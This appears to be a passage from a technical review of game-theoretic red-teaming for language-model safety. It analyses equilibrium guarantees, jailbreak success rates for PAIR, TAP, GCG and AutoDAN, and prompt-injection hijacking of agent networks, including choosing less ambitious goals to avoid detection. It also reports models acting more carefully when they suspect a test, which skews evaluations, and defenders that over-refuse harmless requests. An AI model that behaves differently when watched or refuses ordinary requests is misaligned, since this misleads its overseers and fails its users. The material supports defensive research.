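Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely. In the proof, a harmful answer is worth −1 to the defender and a safe answer is worth at least zero, even if it is just a refusal. The argument is by contradiction:

- Suppose the defender gives a harmful answer to some prompt. An attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1, so the defender's equilibrium payoff can't be higher than −1.
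- A defender who refused everything would get at least zero against any attacker.
- The defender would therefore gain by switching to refusals, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

This requires a safe answer that never scores below zero. The rewards in training don't necessarily provide one, because they penalise refusals of harmless requests. If the reward for harmlessness and the reward for correct refusals both have a weight of 1, the defender's payoffs are:

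| Prompt, according to the judge | Refusal | Safe answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A harmful answer can now score zero if the attacker disguises the prompt so well that the judge considers it harmless, so a score of zero no longer means that the answer was safe. Giving harmlessness the larger weight fixes this, but giving it the smaller weight makes things worse, because refusing a harmless prompt then scores below zero and the defender can no longer fall back on refusing.

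The judge must also be accurate, because the theorem guarantees only an answer that the judge classifies as safe. If the judge misses some kind of harm, the defender can produce it at equilibrium without penalty.

Finally, the training has to reach an equilibrium, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. The trained Qwen2.5-14B defender still gave harmful answers to 37.2 percent of WildJailbreak prompts. If the judge was right that even one of those answers was harmful, and the attacker was allowed to write the prompt that produced it, the defender was not at equilibrium. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach. They take some reassurance from the defender's near-perfect record in training, but that record was only against the attacker it trained with.

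An approximate equilibrium gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose neither side could gain more than g by switching strategies. The defender could get at least zero by refusing everything, so its payoff is at least −g. The attacker can't lower that payoff by more than g by switching to any single prompt, so the defender's average payoff on each prompt is at least −2g. If safe answers to a prompt score zero, the defender gives harmful answers to it at most 2g of the time. An exploitability (g) of 0.05 would limit harmful answers to 10 percent, but showing that exploitability is that low would take a strong search for new attacks on the finished defender.

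The theorem also assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Language models usually vary their answers, and a Nash equilibrium can then include some harmful ones. Suppose there are two prompts, P and Q. On P, the defender can do no better than refuse, which is worth 0, and it always refuses. On Q, it gives a good answer worth 1 60 percent of the time and a harmful answer worth −1 40 percent of the time, for an average of 0.2. The attacker prefers P, where the defender gets less, so it never sends Q. The defender then gains nothing by improving its answers to Q, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

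Wen and colleagues rule this out by using subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter standard for games in which one player moves after seeing the other's move. The defender must give a best answer to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends, so it must always answer Q safely. They prove that if every prompt has at least one answer worth zero or more, the defender never gives an answer worth less than zero, because it could do better by switching to one worth zero or more.

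This standard suits a public chatbot, where anyone can send prompts that the attacker didn't write during training. But MAGIC's training can't enforce the standard, because the defender trains only on the attacker's prompts.

The same reasoning shows why the attacker matters in training. Paulus and colleagues point out that if a defender could choose its answer to each prompt separately, the same strategy would be best against every attacker. A real model can't do this because learning to answer one prompt changes its answers to others, so the attacker's choice of prompts determines which prompts the defender learns to handle well.

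### Fixed and adaptive attacks on the trained defenders

Nasr and colleagues tuned their attacks and defeated most of the 12 published defences they tried. Defenders trained in these games are also weaker against attacks that adapt to them.

Paulus and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen defenders from Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, first with jailbreaks that HarmBench had prepared in advance on other models. They then attacked each defender directly. PAIR and TAP use a language model to revise a prompt after seeing the replies, and GCG uses the defender's own weights to find a string of characters that breaks it. These are the attack success rates in percent:

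| Defender | Prepared attacks | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 |

AdvGame defended well against PAIR and TAP, whose readable prompts resemble those it had trained on. But GCG's strings, which are often meaningless, succeeded about five times as often as the prepared attacks.

Wen and colleagues ran a wider comparison on HarmBench. It included AutoDAN, which evolves prompts, its successor AutoDAN-turbo, and two defences that work while the model is running, Self-Eval and SmoothLLM. Every row below the first uses the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. GCG is missing because it needs the model's weights, which Google doesn't publish for Gemini.

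| Defence | Original requests | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN | AutoDAN-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.5 | 37.5 | 40.6 | 44.4 | 35.0 |
| Qwen, no added defence | 25.6 | 44.4 | 63.8 | 47.8 | 75.0 |
| Self-Eval | 24.1 | 37.2 | 50.0 | 42.8 | 89.1 |
| SmoothLLM | 19.4 | 30.6 | 61.3 | 62.2 | 70.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 19.4 | 31.9 | 40.0 | 30.3 | 66.9 |
| MAGIC | 13.4 | 25.3 | 35.6 | 24.4 | 54.7 |

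Self-RedTeam and SmoothLLM perform equally well on the original requests, but AutoDAN succeeds twice as often against SmoothLLM as against Self-RedTeam. Self-Eval looks slightly better than no defence on the original requests, but against AutoDAN-turbo it is much worse than no defence.

This is a payoff table that can be solved as a zero-sum game between an attacker and a company choosing a defence. Among the Qwen defences, MAGIC is best against every attack, so a company choosing only from those should always use it. AutoDAN-turbo would then succeed 54.7 percent of the time. If Gemini is also available, the best responses form a cycle. AutoDAN-turbo is the best attack on MAGIC, Gemini is the best defence against AutoDAN-turbo, AutoDAN is the best attack on Gemini, and MAGIC is the best defence against AutoDAN. At equilibrium, the company uses Gemini 76 percent of the time and MAGIC 24 percent,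 the attacker splits its attempts about equally between the two versions of AutoDAN, and attacks succeed 39.7 percent of the time. If the company used only Gemini, attacks would succeed 44.4 percent of the time.

The gain of 4.7 points is not much larger than the noise, since each rate comes from about 320 requests per cell and has a standard error of nearly 3 points. The gain also disappears if the attacker can tell which model is answering, because it could then succeed 46.8 percent of the time. An attacker that reads the model's replies has a good chance of identifying the model.

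Repeated attempts weaken all of these defences. Wen and colleagues ran a test with multi-turn conversations and counted an attack as successful if any of ten approaches to the same request worked. Attacks succeeded 94.9 percent of the time against the original Qwen model, 89.9 percent against Self-RedTeam and 85.4 percent against MAGIC.

### Networks of agents exposed to injected instructions

In the games described so far, a run ends once the defender has responded. The Agentic Network Security Game (ANSG), which Lanier and colleagues published in September 2026, covers what happens when a hijacked agent keeps working. The players are an intruder and an administrator, not the agents themselves.

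To hijack an agent, the attacker chooses a target, a goal and one of two channels. It can add its goal to content that the agent will read, which leaves the legitimate task intact, or it can redirect one of the agent's tool calls, such as a request to send a file. Redirecting a tool call does more damage, but the legitimate output goes missing, so the defender is more likely to notice.

Attacks with more valuable goals are easier to detect. Suppose the attacker gets nothing from an attack that the defender detects. A goal worth 10 with a 60 percent risk of detection is worth 4 on average, while a goal worth 5 with a 10 percent risk is worth 4.5, so the attacker should choose the less ambitious goal. If the defender gets better at detecting less ambitious attacks, the attacker might switch to more ambitious ones.

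Re-prompting an agent is the defender's least disruptive action. Resetting the agent removes the attacker's instructions but also erases its history. Isolating it cuts its links to other agents, which stops the infection from spreading.

ANSG keeps pools of strategies and solves a payoff table, as Ma and colleagues did. Lanier and colleagues used it mainly to compare ways of choosing cells, so their results don't show which defence works best. The game also simplifies the agents a great deal, describing each one by whether it is benign or malicious and by the age of its context. An analyst protecting a real system would have to measure how often injected text hijacks the model in use, preferably with adaptive attacks, and adjust the simulator to match.

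### What distorts the payoffs

Suppose a judge misses 10 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. If the true attack success rate is r, the measured rate is:

0.9r + 0.05(1 − r) = 0.05 + 0.85r

A true rate of 2 percent appears as 6.7 percent, and a true rate of 50 percent appears as 47.5 percent. More runs won't correct this. But if the error rates are the same in every cell of a zero-sum table, every payoff changes by the same linear rule, so the equilibrium mixtures don't change and only the reported value of the game is wrong.

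The judge's errors can change the equilibrium if they differ between cells, and training tends to produce such differences because both models learn whatever the judge rewards. Paulus and colleagues saw signs of this when their judge scored answers singly instead of comparing them in pairs. Rewards during training looked better, but the attack success rate on HarmBench was 14.1 percent, compared with 4.7 percent for paired comparisons. Liu and colleagues checked for the same problem by training with one judge and testing with another, and most of the safety gains remained. As a further check, an analyst can have people label a sample of answers from the cells that the equilibrium uses.

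The attacker can also score by turning a harmful request into a harmless one, even though a helpful answer to a harmless request is not a failure of the defence. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the share of rewritten prompts that matched their seed prompts fell to about 60 percent. A judge has to check the prompt as well as the answer, or the payoff table will overstate the attacker's strength.

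A table that scores only harmful answers favours defenders that refuse too often, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. When Liu and colleagues tested LLM-LAT, another training method, it nearly eliminated harmful answers from a Llama model, but the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered fell from 92.4 to 0.4 percent. AdvGame's Llama defender answered 69.9 percent of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, down from 98.8 percent, which is a much larger loss than the "slightly decreased compliance" that Paulus and colleagues describe.

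All four training methods penalise needless refusals, and three of them also reward the attacker for causing them. This reward makes sense if the attacker wants to disrupt a service, but most needless refusals affect ordinary users who aren't trying to trick the model. The analyst can measure those refusals on normal traffic and subtract a fixed loss for each defence, which keeps the game zero-sum after the adjustment described earlier.

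Models that suspect they are being tested are harder to account for. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that reasoning models playing the attacker often recognised the task as adversarial and held back. Given only the attack instructions, one of these models, Qwen3.5-9B, succeeded on 0.5 percent of HarmBench requests against GPT-4.1, but on 71 percent after training that penalised holding back. A table that included only the untrained version would have made GPT-4.1 look almost perfectly safe.

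A defender that behaves more carefully when it detects a possible test would have the same effect. Suppose attacks succeed 5 percent of the time when the model detects a possible test and 30 percent when it doesn't. If it detects one in 90 percent of simulated runs but only 10 percent of real conversations, the table will show a 7.5 percent success rate for attacks, while the rate against the deployed system will be 27.5 percent. Making the simulated conversations resemble real ones should narrow the gap. The analyst can also compare runs where the model's written reasoning mentions a test with runs where it doesn't, though a model may detect a possible test without writing it down.
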